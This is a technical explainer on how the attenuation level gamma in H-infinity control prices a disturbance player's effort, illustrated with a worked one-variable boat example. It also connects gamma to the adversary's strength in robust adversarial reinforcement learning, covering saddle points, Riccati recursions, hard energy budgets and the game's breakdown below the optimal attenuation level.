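# The attenuation level as adversary strength in H-infinity games and adversarially trained agents

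## Background: controllers, disturbances and agents trained against an adversary

H-infinity control is a branch of control theory, the engineering discipline of steering physical systems such as aircraft, engines and chemical plants. It deals with disturbances such as a gust, a shifting load or an error in the engineer's model of the system. Other methods assume a probability distribution for these disturbances, while an H-infinity designer limits the harm that the worst one could do. A positive number called the attenuation level, written gamma (γ), bounds how large the system's output may grow relative to the disturbance. In a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the disturbance, gamma also sets the opponent's penalty for using larger disturbances, and therefore how strong the opponent is.

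Researchers have borrowed the opponent from H-infinity control for use in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. One agent learns a task while another learns to disrupt it. Whoever trains the pair has to decide how strong the adversary may be, and usually sets that strength with a parameter other than gamma.

### The system, its cost and its energy

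The control side starts from a linear system that moves in discrete time steps:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k)$$

Here $k$ counts the steps and $x(k)$ is the state, a list of numbers describing the system at step $k$. For a pendulum on a cart, these would be the positions and velocities of both. The controller's input $u(k)$ might be the force of a motor. The disturbance $w(k)$ covers everything else that moves the state. The matrix $A$ describes how the system evolves by itself, and $B$ describes how the input affects the state. The controller computes $u(k)$ from the states it has observed so far, before $w(k)$ takes effect.

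A quadratic cost measures how badly things go:

$$J = \sum_k \left( x(k)^{\top} Q\, x(k) + u(k)^{\top} R\, u(k) \right)$$

The designer picks the weights $Q$ and $R$, which balance state deviations against control effort. Without an adversary, the controller that minimizes this cost is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool since the 1960s and the natural baseline for more cautious controllers.

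The energy of a signal is, by convention, the sum of its squared size over time, not a quantity in joules. One push of size 2 has energy 4, the same as four pushes of size 1. We stack the weighted state and the weighted input into a single output signal $z$, scaled so that $|z(k)|^2$ equals the cost of step $k$. The total cost is then the energy of $z$, which we can compare directly with the energy of $w$.

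### Gain, and what a bound on it promises

Start the system at rest, with $x(0) = 0$, and fix a controller. The gain of the controlled system is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size that any disturbance of finite energy can produce:

$$\text{gain} = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k |w(k)|^2$$

The symbol "sup" denotes the least upper bound, which the ratio may approach but never reach. The system must start from rest because otherwise it would accumulate cost even without a disturbance, and the ratio would have no bound.

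Engineers call this gain the H-infinity norm. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, relates it to an older description of a system, a curve showing how much the system amplifies a pure oscillation at each frequency. The norm is the peak of that curve. The H stands for Hardy, after whom mathematicians named the space of functions the theory uses. Kwakernaak finds the name "somewhat unfortunate".

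A controller keeps the gain below $\gamma$ if, for every disturbance of finite energy, the output energy stays below $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy. This is a worst-case guarantee that involves no averaging or probability. *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020), a survey, describes the field's standard problem as deciding whether, for a given system and a desired $\gamma$, some controller that uses only past and present measurements can meet this bound, and finding one if so.

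The guarantee also covers errors in the model, which is much of its appeal. If the real system differs from the model, one can treat the difference as a disturbance that the system's output generates and feeds back. The small gain theorem guarantees that this loop stays stable as long as the system's gain multiplied by the gain of the modeling error is below one. A controller that keeps the system's gain below 2 therefore tolerates any stable modeling error with a gain of at most one half, including errors the designer did not anticipate.

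### An example with one number

The smallest useful case has a single number for its state:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), \qquad \text{cost } \sum_k \left( x(k)^2 + u(k)^2 \right)$$

A boat that should hold its position is a simple example. The state is its distance from the mark, the input is a correction by the engine, and the disturbance is a push from the current. Without correction, the boat stays where the last push left it. A single push of size 1 then adds a penalty of 1 at every later step, so the total penalty is infinite, and so is the gain of doing nothing.

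Suppose the controller corrects half the error at each step, $u(k) = -x(k)/2$. Under a steady push of 1 per step, the state approaches 2 and the correction approaches −1, so the cost per step approaches $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, against a disturbance energy of 1. A steady push is the worst case for this controller, so its gain is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. No finite push reaches this gain, but a long enough steady push comes arbitrarily close. If the push alternates between +1 and −1, the cost per step approaches 5/9, so the controller attenuates that disturbance.

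If the controller corrects the whole error, $u(k) = -x(k)$, each new state equals the most recent disturbance. Each disturbance then adds twice its own square to the cost, so the gain is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, for any disturbance. This controller meets a requirement that the gain stay below 2, which the half-correcting one does not. Solving the game shows whether another controller can achieve a gain below $\sqrt{2}$.

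However, the full correction does worse than the half correction if the boat receives a single push of 1 and no further disturbance. The full correction then has a cost of 2, and the half correction has a cost of 5/3. Control engineers call a design conservative when it gives up too much performance in milder cases to protect against the worst one. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) bounds this loss by comparing the H-infinity controller with a clairvoyant one that knows the entire disturbance in advance. For a certain set of starting states, the H-infinity controller's extra cost is at most $k_1 d + k_2 d^2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants and $d$ is the distance between the actual disturbance and the worst-case disturbance the controller was designed for.

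### Zero-sum games and saddle points

Finding the best controller against the worst disturbance amounts to solving a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The controller picks $u$ to make a payoff small, and an imaginary disturbance player, introduced to find the worst case, picks $w$ to make it large. The order of moves can matter. Suppose each player picks a number between −1 and 1, and the payoff is the squared difference $(u-w)^2$. If the disturbance player moves second, the controller's best choice is 0, which gives a payoff of 1. If the controller moves second, it copies the other number and the payoff is 0. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025) call this a second-mover advantage in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*. In robust control, the disturbance player has this advantage.

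At a saddle point the advantage disappears. A pair of choices $(u^*, w^*)$ with payoff $f$ is a saddle point if neither player can gain by changing only their own choice:

$$f(u^*, w) \;\le\; f(u^*, w^*) \;\le\; f(u, w^*) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } w$$

The payoff at a saddle point is the value of the game, and it is the same whoever moves first. The game with payoff $(u-w)^2$ has no saddle point when each player simply picks a number. Adding a penalty of $2w^2$ on the disturbance player changes the payoff to $(u-w)^2 - 2w^2$, which has a saddle point at $u = w = 0$. If only the disturbance player moves away from that point, the payoff falls to $-w^2$, and if only the controller does, it rises to $u^2$, so neither gains by moving. Gamma enters the control game through the same kind of penalty on the size of the disturbance.

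Control theorists began using games for minimax designs in the 1960s, when the theory of games that unfold over time was still new. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, think this is why the early attempts produced no general method. H-infinity control began separately, with a 1979 conference paper by George Zames and its full version, Zames (1981), *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*. Zames pointed out that engineers often know only that a disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for instance, it may be any one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. Methods that assumed a single known spectrum did not fit this situation. Zames worked with frequencies and did not treat the disturbance as an opponent in a game.

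The game approach reappeared about ten years later, when *Discrete time H∞ control* (1989) derived all the controllers that meet a given bound from a linear-quadratic game. Tamer Başar taught a short course on the approach in October 1990, and his book on it with Pierre Bernhard followed in 1991, according to Başar's list of publications.

### Agents that learn against an adversary

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run. Researchers usually discount that sum by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by the discount factor, a number between zero and one, raised to the power $k$. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value, while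 at 0.9 it keeps almost none. A controller is a policy and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so an opponent that maximizes cost in control minimizes reward in reinforcement learning. But a reinforcement learning agent can learn from experience without knowing $A$ and $B$, or even whether the system is linear.

But robots mostly learn in simulators, whose masses and frictions never quite match the real ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005; first version 2000) addressed this by applying the H-infinity game, including gamma, to learning. A control agent learned to swing up a pendulum and balance it while a disturbing agent learned to interfere. Morimoto and Doya then tripled the pendulum's weight and raised its friction thirtyfold. The robust controller could still swing it up, but a controller trained without the disturbing agent could not. On the original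 pendulum, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings, the same trade-off as with the boat.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) introduced the version that caught on, with two agents called the protagonist and the adversary. It also treats an error in the simulator as a missing force. For example, more friction than expected is an extra force at the point of contact, against the motion. The protagonist trains for a while with the adversary frozen, then the two swap roles, and the cycle repeats. The adversary can learn subtle strategies. In the cart-and-pole task, when the pole is leaning and the cart is still, it pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, it pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up more to keep the pole from falling. Pushing backwards would help the protagonist, which could then slow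 down.

Pinto and colleagues acknowledge a debt to Başar and Bernhard, but they limit the adversary's force instead of penalizing it as the control game does. The scheme is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), for example, applies the same alternating training to small uncrewed aircraft. The adversary's strength also remains a concern. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trace the approach back to H-infinity games and note that an unregulated adversary can increase the cost function without limit by pushing harder, at which point the protagonist stops learning anything useful.

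### Two conventions that trip readers up

A lower gamma means a stronger adversary. Most strength parameters work the other way, including the force limit of Pinto and colleagues, where a higher value means a stronger adversary. The game penalizes the disturbance player by $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy it uses, so lowering gamma reduces the penalty and lets the player push harder. Gamma also sets how much influence from the disturbance the designer will tolerate, and a lower value means tolerating less. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (2026) states this explicitly and warns that if the chosen level is too small, there may be no controller that achieves it.

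Gamma is also easy to misread because reinforcement learning uses the same letter for the discount factor. Two papers from September 2026 use gamma differently in two-player zero-sum games. In *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026), it is the attenuation level and sets the penalty on the disturbance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), it is the discount factor, which determines how much the future counts and does not penalize the adversary's actions. Sometimes the value makes the meaning clear, since 1.5 is an ordinary attenuation level but useless as a discount factor, though 0.9 could be either. Morimoto and Doya, who needed both ideas in one equation, kept gamma for the disturbance and expressed discounting through a time constant. From here on, gamma means the attenuation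 level, and "discount factor" is written out in full.

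## How the attenuation level prices the disturbance player's effort

In the game that Başar and Bernhard solve, the disturbance player may push as hard as it likes but pays for the effort. The payoff is the controller's cost minus $\gamma^2$ times the energy of the disturbance:

$$L_\gamma(u,w) = \sum_k \left( x(k)^{\top} Q\, x(k) + u(k)^{\top} R\, u(k) - \gamma^2 |w(k)|^2 \right)$$

At $\gamma = 2$ a push of size 1 carries a penalty of 4, so it benefits the player only if it adds more than 4 to the controller's cost over the rest of the run. Karapetyan and colleagues call the game with this penalty the soft-constrained version of the worst-case problem. In the original problem, the disturbance has a hard limit on its total energy and no penalty within that limit. The soft-constrained game is easier to solve because it can be solved one step at a time, without tracking how much energy the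 player has left.

### One step by hand

Take the boat from the background section, at distance $x$ from its mark, with one move to go. Suppose that ending up at a new position costs $m$ times the square of that position. The payoff is then

$$x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2 + m\,(x + u + w)^2$$

The disturbance player's best push follows from setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero:

$$w = \frac{m}{\gamma^2 - m}\,(x+u)$$

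The push is proportional to $x+u$, the error that the correction leaves behind, and it points away from the mark. The formula holds only if $\gamma^2 > m$, since otherwise a bigger push always earns more than it costs and the best payoff is infinite. Putting the push back into the payoff leaves a problem in $u$ alone:

$$x^2 + u^2 + F\,(x+u)^2, \qquad F = \frac{m}{1 - m/\gamma^2}$$

This is an ordinary LQR step with $F$ in place of $m$. The adversary affects the controller only by multiplying the future cost by a factor that is close to 1 when $\gamma$ is large and grows without limit as $\gamma^2$ decreases to $m$. The best correction is $u = -\frac{F}{1+F}\,x$.

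With $m = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the inflated cost is $F = 4/3$. The controller corrects 4/7 of the error, compared with half under LQR, and the disturbance player pushes the boat outward by $x/7$. Solving in the opposite order, with the controller responding to a known push, gives the same two numbers, so the pair is a saddle point.

### The recursion and the saddle point

After the step, the payoff from position $x$ is again a constant times $x^2$, with the new constant $1 + F/(1+F)$. We can feed that constant into the step before and work backwards from the end of the run to its start. For matrices, Karapetyan and colleagues write the recursion as

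$$\Lambda_k = I + \left(B R^{-1} B^{\top} - \gamma^{-2} I\right) M_{k+1}, \qquad M_k = Q + A^{\top} M_{k+1} \Lambda_k^{-1} A$$

This is the Riccati equation of the game. The matrix $M_k$ takes the place of $m$, and the recursion starts at the last step with the weight the designer puts on the final state. Inside the bracket of $\Lambda_k$, the term $BR^{-1}B^{\top}$ measures how far the controller can move the state for a given penalty. The term $\gamma^{-2}I$ measures the same for the disturbance player and has the opposite sign. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, this second term vanishes, leaving the Riccati equation of LQR.

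Both strategies are linear in the current state:

$$u(k) = -R^{-1}B^{\top} M_{k+1}\Lambda_k^{-1} A\,x(k), \qquad w(k) = \gamma^{-2} M_{k+1}\Lambda_k^{-1} A\,x(k)$$

The saddle-point theorem has one condition, which is that the matrix $\gamma^2 I - M_{k+1}$ must be positive definite at every step, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. This is the matrix form of $\gamma^2 > m$. The payoff then curves upward in $u$ and downward in $w$, the two strategies form a saddle point, and the value of the game is $x(0)^{\top} M_0\, x(0)$.

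On a long run the matrices $M_k$ usually settle down to a constant $M$, and each player can use a fixed rule throughout. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider endless runs in which random noise also disturbs the system. They prove that some controller achieves a finite value if and only if the equation for the constant $M$ has a solution that is positive semidefinite and smaller than $\gamma^2 I$. The controller built from that solution also stabilizes the system. In continuous time the equation has a different form, but little else changes. In *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, the value is also a quadratic function of the starting state at every attenuation level above the optimal one.

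### Why solving the game bounds the gain

So far gamma is only a price in an imaginary game. To see that it also bounds the gain, fix the controller at its steady strategy and let the disturbance be anything at all. By construction of $M$, the best that any push can do in a single step is to reach equality in

$$|z(k)|^2 - \gamma^2 |w(k)|^2 + x(k+1)^{\top} M\, x(k+1) \;\le\; x(k)^{\top} M\, x(k)$$

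Now add up these inequalities over a run. The terms with $M$ cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last, and the last is never negative, so we can drop it:

$$\sum_k |z(k)|^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2 \sum_k |w(k)|^2 + x(0)^{\top} M\, x(0)$$

If the system starts at rest, the final term is zero. The output energy is then at most $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy, so the gain is at most $\gamma$. This argument does not depend on the disturbance player's strategy, so it also holds when the disturbances to the boat are not adversarial, such as gusts, random noise or a steady current. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, give the same bound and include the term for a system that does not start at rest, a term that will matter for budgets.

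### The boat at different prices

For the boat, $A = B = Q = R = 1$, and the constant equation reads

$$M = 1 + \frac{M}{1 + sM}, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}$$

Clearing the fraction gives $M^2 - M - 1/s = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$M = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4/s}}{2}$$

The controller plays $u = -Kx$ with $K = M - 1$, and the disturbance player responds with $w = Kx/\gamma^2$. $K$, called the feedback gain, is the share of the error that the controller corrects at each step. It is not the same as the gain between disturbance and output.

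| $\gamma$ | $M$ | Feedback gain $K$ | Worst disturbance | Actual gain from disturbance to output | Cost after a single push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (LQR) | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0 | 1.902 | 1.618 |
| 5 | 1.637 | 0.637 | 0.025x | 1.862 | 1.619 |
| 3 | 1.673 | 0.673 | 0.075x | 1.792 | 1.627 |
| 2 | 1.758 | 0.758 | 0.190x | 1.655 | 1.673 |
| 1.73 | 1.823 | 0.823 | 0.274x | 1.574 | 1.731 |
| 1.5 | 1.932 | 0.932 | 0.414x | 1.467 | 1.877 |
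| 1.41 (limit) | 2 | 1 | 0.5x | 1.414 | 2 |

As $\gamma^2$ falls, the disturbance player pushes harder and the controller corrects more. The range ends at $\gamma^2 = 2$, where $M$ equals $\gamma^2$. The inflated future cost $F$ becomes infinite there, so the controller's only sensible response is to correct the entire error.

The fifth column holds the true gain, $\sqrt{1 + 1/K^2}$, which a steady push approaches. It never exceeds the guarantee and is often well below it. LQR has a gain of about 1.90, so it already meets a requirement that the gain stay below 2. Solving the game at $\gamma = 2$ still returns a more cautious controller, because the game also accounts for the boat starting away from its mark. At $\gamma = 2$ and a starting distance $x_0$, the disturbance player can get a payoff of about $1.92\,x_0^2$ against LQR, but only $1.76\,x_0^2$ against the game's controller.

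The last column shows how this caution affects cost when disturbances are mild. Going from LQR to $\gamma = 3$ adds about half a percent, while going from 1.5 to 1.41 adds more than 6 percent. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern in general. They derive upper and lower bounds on the cautious controller's extra cost under ordinary random noise, and both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\gamma^4$. The constants depend on how easily inputs and disturbances can move the system, so the extra cost is much larger in some systems than in others.

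### A hard budget when the system starts at rest

A hard budget seems the more natural way to limit an opponent, and it is also older. According to Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, Gadzhiev solved a game with an energy budget in the early 1960s and obtained a nonlinear controller for a linear system. Work on such games then stalled, which they attribute to the order of moves: in the cases of interest the game has no saddle point, so methods that search for one fail. Zames's formulation introduced gamma, but it also shifted the field's focus toward systems that start at rest, and the older results on budgets stayed largely disconnected from the new theory.

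If a system starts at rest, the best controller does not depend on $\alpha$, the limit on the disturbance's total energy. Under a linear controller, doubling every push doubles all states and corrections, so the energy and the cost both quadruple. The worst cost is therefore $\alpha$ times the squared gain of the controlled system, and minimizing it means minimizing the gain. For the boat, the best controller corrects the full error whether $\alpha$ is 1 or 100, and only the worst cost changes, from 2 to 200.

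Raising gamma makes the design milder because it increases the penalty on the opponent's effort, but shrinking the opponent's budget does not. Karapetyan and colleagues add that the penalized game and the hard-budget problem coincide only at the lowest gamma for which the game has a solution. At any higher gamma, the game's controller is suboptimal against an opponent with a hard budget when the system starts from rest.

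### A hard budget when it does not

If the boat starts at a distance $x_0$, scaling no longer settles the matter, because doubling the pushes does not double the starting distance. The bound from the summed inequalities helps here. Against a disturbance with budget $\alpha$, the controller for a given gamma never costs more than $M x_0^2 + \gamma^2 \alpha$. We are free to choose gamma, so we can look for the level with the best guarantee:

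$$\min_{\gamma \ge \gamma^*} \; M(\gamma)\,x_0^2 + \gamma^2 \alpha$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the optimal attenuation level, the lower end of the usable range. For the boat it is $\sqrt{2}$. Lowering $\gamma$ shrinks the budget term but increases $M$. Mannini and Rawlings prove that, for runs of finite length and under mild conditions, this minimum is the exact value of the hard-budget game. They write $\lambda$ for $\gamma^2$ and treat it as a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to replace a constraint with a penalty.

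The right multiplier on the disturbance's energy is the one at which the disturbance player would choose to use exactly its energy budget. Mannini and Rawlings show this through the slope of the function being minimized, which is proportional to the budget minus the energy that the worst disturbance uses at that multiplier. The multiplier has to rise if the player would exceed its budget and fall if the player would use less, but it can't fall below a fixed threshold. Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings, in *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems*, work out the disturbance player's maximum explicitly and find that it is infinite below this threshold. A larger budget can therefore lower gamma only as far as $\gamma^*$.

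For the boat, the turning point takes one line of arithmetic. At $\gamma^2 = 2$ the controller cancels the whole error and the player pushes by half the current distance, so the distance halves at every step. The pushes are $x_0/2$, $x_0/4$, $x_0/8$ and so on, with a total energy of

$$x_0^2 \left( \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots \right) = \frac{x_0^2}{3}$$

If the budget is at least this large, the price sits at its lower limit. The switch falls where $x_0^2 = 3\alpha$.

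Mannini and colleagues use the same system with a budget of 1 and put the switch at $\pm\sqrt{3}$, which agrees. Strictly, that value is for an infinite horizon. Their example has only two steps, in which the worst disturbance can use at most $5x_0^2/16$, and this would move the switch out slightly, to about ±1.79. The later *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-B* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) gives the infinite-horizon interval as −2 to 2 but then treats $x_0 = 2$ as a point outside it. The slope of $M$ at $\gamma^2 = 2$ is −1/3, which again gives $\sqrt{3}$.

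The following values are for a boat that starts at distance 4 with an endless run ahead:

| Energy budget | Matching $\gamma$ | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ (LQR) | −2.47 |
| 0.11 | 3 | −2.69 |
| 0.71 | 2 | −3.03 |
| 1.51 | 1.73 | −3.29 |
| 3.58 | 1.5 | −3.73 |
| 5.33 | 1.41 | −4 |
| 10 | 1.41 | −4 |

Beyond 5.33, more budget changes nothing about how the controller acts.

### Two regions of starting states

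The price depends on $|x_0|/\sqrt{\alpha}$, the size of the starting state relative to the square root of the budget. Mannini and colleagues use this ratio to divide the starting states into two regions. In the inner region, which contains the origin, the price stays at its lower limit and the optimal controller is the linear H-infinity controller. In the outer region, the price varies with the state, so the controller is nonlinear even though the system is linear. Very far from the origin, it approaches the LQR controller. A boat far from its mark will incur a large cost whatever the current does, and a small disturbance budget can add little to that cost.

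In this limit gamma grows without bound, as the first row of the table suggests. The theorem is right, but in the printed proof the multiplier falls to its lower bound instead. This looks like a slip, since LQR is the limit of a high penalty on the disturbance.

In the outer region, the hard-budget game has a saddle point, so the order of moves does not matter. In the inner region it has no saddle point, and the disturbance player does better by moving second. This is because, as in the game with payoff $(u-w)^2$ in the background section, the payoff curves upward in $w$ when there is no penalty on effort. The disturbance player therefore always does best at the edge of what is allowed, and the best direction depends on what the controller has just done.

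Mannini and Rawlings turn this into a working controller. At each step, it measures the state, works out how much of the budget past disturbances have used, solves the one-variable problem again and applies the resulting correction. Suppose the boat starts at 4.76 with a budget of 1. The matching attenuation level is $\gamma = 2$, and the controller corrects 76 percent of the error. If the worst push occurs, the distance and the remaining budget shrink together, and $\gamma$ stays at 2. If the first step is calm, the boat ends up at 1.15 with the whole budget unspent, which puts it in the inner region, where the controller corrects the full error. The controller becomes more cautious after a calm period because an opponent with unspent budget is more dangerous when the boat is close to its target.

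In some systems, the inner region is a single point. Mannini and colleagues also try $A = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.2$ with $B = R = 1$, for which the H-infinity controller has a feedback gain of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for LQR. At the lowest attenuation level, the worst disturbance in this system holds the state at its starting point forever. This takes unlimited energy unless the state starts at zero, so no finite budget is large enough for any other starting point. The inner region is therefore just $x = 0$, and the standard H-infinity controller is optimal against a finite budget only when the state starts there.

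How much the nonlinear controller saves in practice depends on where the state spends its time. In simulations of 12,000 steps, Mannini and colleagues applied the worst disturbance in the outer region and random ones in the inner region. For the boat's system, the nonlinear controller initially saved 8 percent compared with standard H-infinity control, but the state then entered the inner region and stayed there, where the two controllers were identical. With $A = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.4$, the disturbances kept pushing the state back into the outer region, and a saving of 8 percent persisted.

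Rawlings and Mannini compared H-infinity control with LQR in randomized trials on models of a car's suspension and a chemical reactor, with disturbances such as road bumps and changes in the feed. LQR did better in about 70 percent of the cases on each model. No opponent chose these disturbances, so a controller designed to face one was bound to do worse in many cases.

### Budgets in the presence of noise

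Constant random noise keeps a system from ever coming to rest, so a limit on the adversary's energy still matters however long the run. Lee and colleagues study a system with both ordinary noise and an adversary whose average energy per step is limited. They solve the problem by bisection on gamma. At each trial level, they solve the soft-constrained game and compute the average energy of its worst disturbance, then raise gamma if that energy exceeds the limit and lower it if it falls below.

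The resulting $\gamma$ depends on the noise as well as the budget, so an adversary that is formidable in a quiet system can be negligible in a noisy one with the same budget. For the boat with noise of variance 1, their formulas give $\gamma = 3$ for an adversary limited to an average energy of 0.06 per step, $\gamma = 2$ for a limit of 0.76, and $\gamma = 1.5$ for a limit of 48. If the noise were about twelve times stronger, the limit of 0.76 would give $\gamma = 3$ instead.

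With noise, the problem can also be posed without an adversary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, consider a controller that minimizes the average of an exponential function of the cost, which gives rare high-cost runs a heavy weight set by a parameter $\beta$. When the noise has unit covariance, $\beta$ appears in the Riccati equation exactly where $1/\gamma^2$ appears in the game's, and it too has an upper limit. Extreme aversion to risk therefore leads to the same controller as a very small penalty on the disturbance.

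A limit on the disturbance at each step is a different constraint from a limit on its total energy, and a single multiplier cannot represent it. In *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026), per-step limits require a separate multiplier for each step. The force caps in adversarial reinforcement learning are also per-step limits. The opponent cannot save energy for one large push, but the energy it uses at one step doesn't reduce what it can use later. For example, a cap of 1 per step permits a total energy of 40 over 40 steps.

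### Gamma as a margin for errors in the model

The bound from the summed inequalities also explains the tolerance for modeling errors that the background section took from the small gain theorem. There, an error in the model turns the output $z$ into an additional push $w$. Let $\delta$ be the gain of this unmodelled feedback, so that the energy of $w$ is at most $\delta^2$ times the energy of $z$. Substituting this into the bound gives

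$$\sum_k |z(k)|^2 \;\le\; \frac{x(0)^{\top} M\, x(0)}{1 - \gamma^2\delta^2} \qquad \text{if } \delta < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Control theorists call a controller robustly stabilizing at level gamma if it stabilizes the system and keeps the gain below gamma. With such a controller, the output energy stays finite under any unmodelled feedback with a gain below $1/\gamma$, even if the feedback is nonlinear or involves delays. Lowering gamma from 2 to 1.5 raises this limit from 0.5 to 0.67.

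The boat example shows how tight the margin can be. Suppose the distance grows by a fraction $a$ per step without any help from the current, and the engine delivers $1+b$ times the intended force. These errors act as a disturbance $w = ax + bu$ with gain $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. The full correction has a gain of 1.414, so it should withstand any error with a gain below $1/1.414 = 0.707$. At $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the error gain is exactly 0.707. The drift turns $x$ into $1.5x$, the weakened engine takes off $0.5x$, and the boat stays where it is. Increasing both errors in proportion makes the distance grow. Under LQR, the boat stops returning at an error gain of 0.526, when the drift is 45 percent and the engine loses 28 percent of its force.

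The margin can be too pessimistic when the engineer knows what kind of error to expect. If only the engine is off and $a = 0$, the full correction turns $x$ into $-bx$, and the boat returns to its mark as long as the force is between zero and twice the intended one. The small gain theorem guarantees this only for errors of up to about 71 percent, although the true limit is 100 percent.

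## The optimal attenuation level and the breakdown below it

Each controller has its own gain, and the optimal attenuation level $\gamma^*$ is the greatest lower bound of all these gains:

$$\gamma^* = \inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{w \neq 0}\ \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over every rule that computes the input from the states observed so far, and the system starts at rest. *Robustness of Minimax Controllers to Nonlinear Perturbations* (Pan and Başar, 1994) uses this definition and allows for the possibility that no controller attains the bound. In the boat example, the full correction attains it, with a gain of $\sqrt 2$. If the boat instead moved in continuous time, with velocity $u + w$, correcting at a rate of $K$ times the distance would give a gain of $\sqrt{1 + 1/K^2}$. This gain falls toward 1 as $K$ grows but never reaches it, so $\gamma^* = 1$ and no controller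 attains it.

The soft-constrained game has a finite value when the attenuation level $\gamma$ is above $\gamma^*$. The breakdown is that this value becomes infinite when $\gamma$ falls below $\gamma^*$.

### Why the value is infinite

Take any $\gamma$ below $\gamma^*$ and any linear controller. By definition the controller's gain is at least $\gamma^*$, so it exceeds $\gamma$. Some disturbance $w$ of finite energy therefore produces more than $\gamma^2$ units of output energy per unit of its own, which gives it a positive payoff:

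$$L_\gamma(w) = \lVert z \rVert^2 - \gamma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 > 0$$

Now multiply every push in this disturbance by $t$. As with the hard budget in the previous section, a start from rest means that the cost and the energy both grow by $t^2$, and so does the payoff:

$$L_\gamma(t\,w) = t^2\, L_\gamma(w)$$

The player can choose $t$ as large as it likes, so the payoff has no upper bound.

Starting away from rest would not help the controller, because it would only add a constant and a term proportional to $t$, both of which the $t^2$ term eventually outgrows. But the argument works only if the penalty grows no faster than the cost. If the penalty grew with the fourth power of the disturbance, large disturbances would make the payoff negative, and the best payoff would be finite.

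When the system starts from rest, the value of the game is zero above $\gamma^*$ and infinite below it. Above $\gamma^*$, some controller ensures that no disturbance has a positive payoff, so the disturbance player does best by applying no disturbance.

This argument doesn't cover nonlinear controllers, which could respond disproportionately strongly to large disturbances, so their payoff need not scale with $t^2$. Working backwards through the game one step at a time covers this case.

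### The same event in the Riccati equation

In the one-step problem of the previous section, the adversary has a best push only while $\gamma^2 > m$. Once $m$ exceeds $\gamma^2$, the payoff is an upward-opening parabola in $w$, so it has no maximum. In a system with several states, the payoff has no maximum if even one eigenvalue of $M_{k+1}$ exceeds $\gamma^2$, because the adversary can push along the corresponding eigenvector.

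Suppose the backward recursion has run without trouble from the end of the game to $M_{k+1}$, and this matrix has an eigenvalue $\lambda > \gamma^2$ with unit eigenvector $v$. The disturbance player does nothing before step $k$. At step $k$, it waits for the controller to commit to $u(k)$ and then pushes by $tv$, choosing the sign of $v$ so that the push adds to whatever error the controller left in that direction. From then on it plays its saddle-point strategy, which secures at least $x(k+1)^{\top} M_{k+1}\, x(k+1)$. Its total payoff is at least

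$$t^2\,(\lambda - \gamma^2)$$

and this grows without limit whether the controller is linear or not. A controller with a memory fares no better. Bernhard, in *Linear-Quadratic, Two-Person, Zero-Sum Differential Games*, proves the continuous-time counterpart for strategies that may use everything that has happened so far. Either the game has a saddle point, in which both players need only the current state, or the disturbance player can make the payoff arbitrarily large.

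For the boat, let the penalty on the final position be $x^2$ and set $\gamma^2 = 1.8$. Computed backwards from the final step, the constant $m$ takes the values 1, 1.692 and 1.966. A two-step game uses only the first two values, both below 1.8, so it has a solution. A three-step game also uses 1.966, which exceeds 1.8, so it breaks down.

In the three-step game, the boat starts on its mark, so the controller has nothing to correct, and the disturbance player pushes by 1. The controller then corrects 97 percent of the error, the player pushes by 0.537, the controller corrects 69 percent of the new error, and the player finishes with a push of 0.220. The total cost is 2.571. The pushes have an energy of 1.336, so the player's penalty is $1.8 \times 1.336 = 2.405$ and its net gain is 0.166. With pushes ten times as large the net gain is 16.6, and with pushes a hundred times as large it is about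 1,660.

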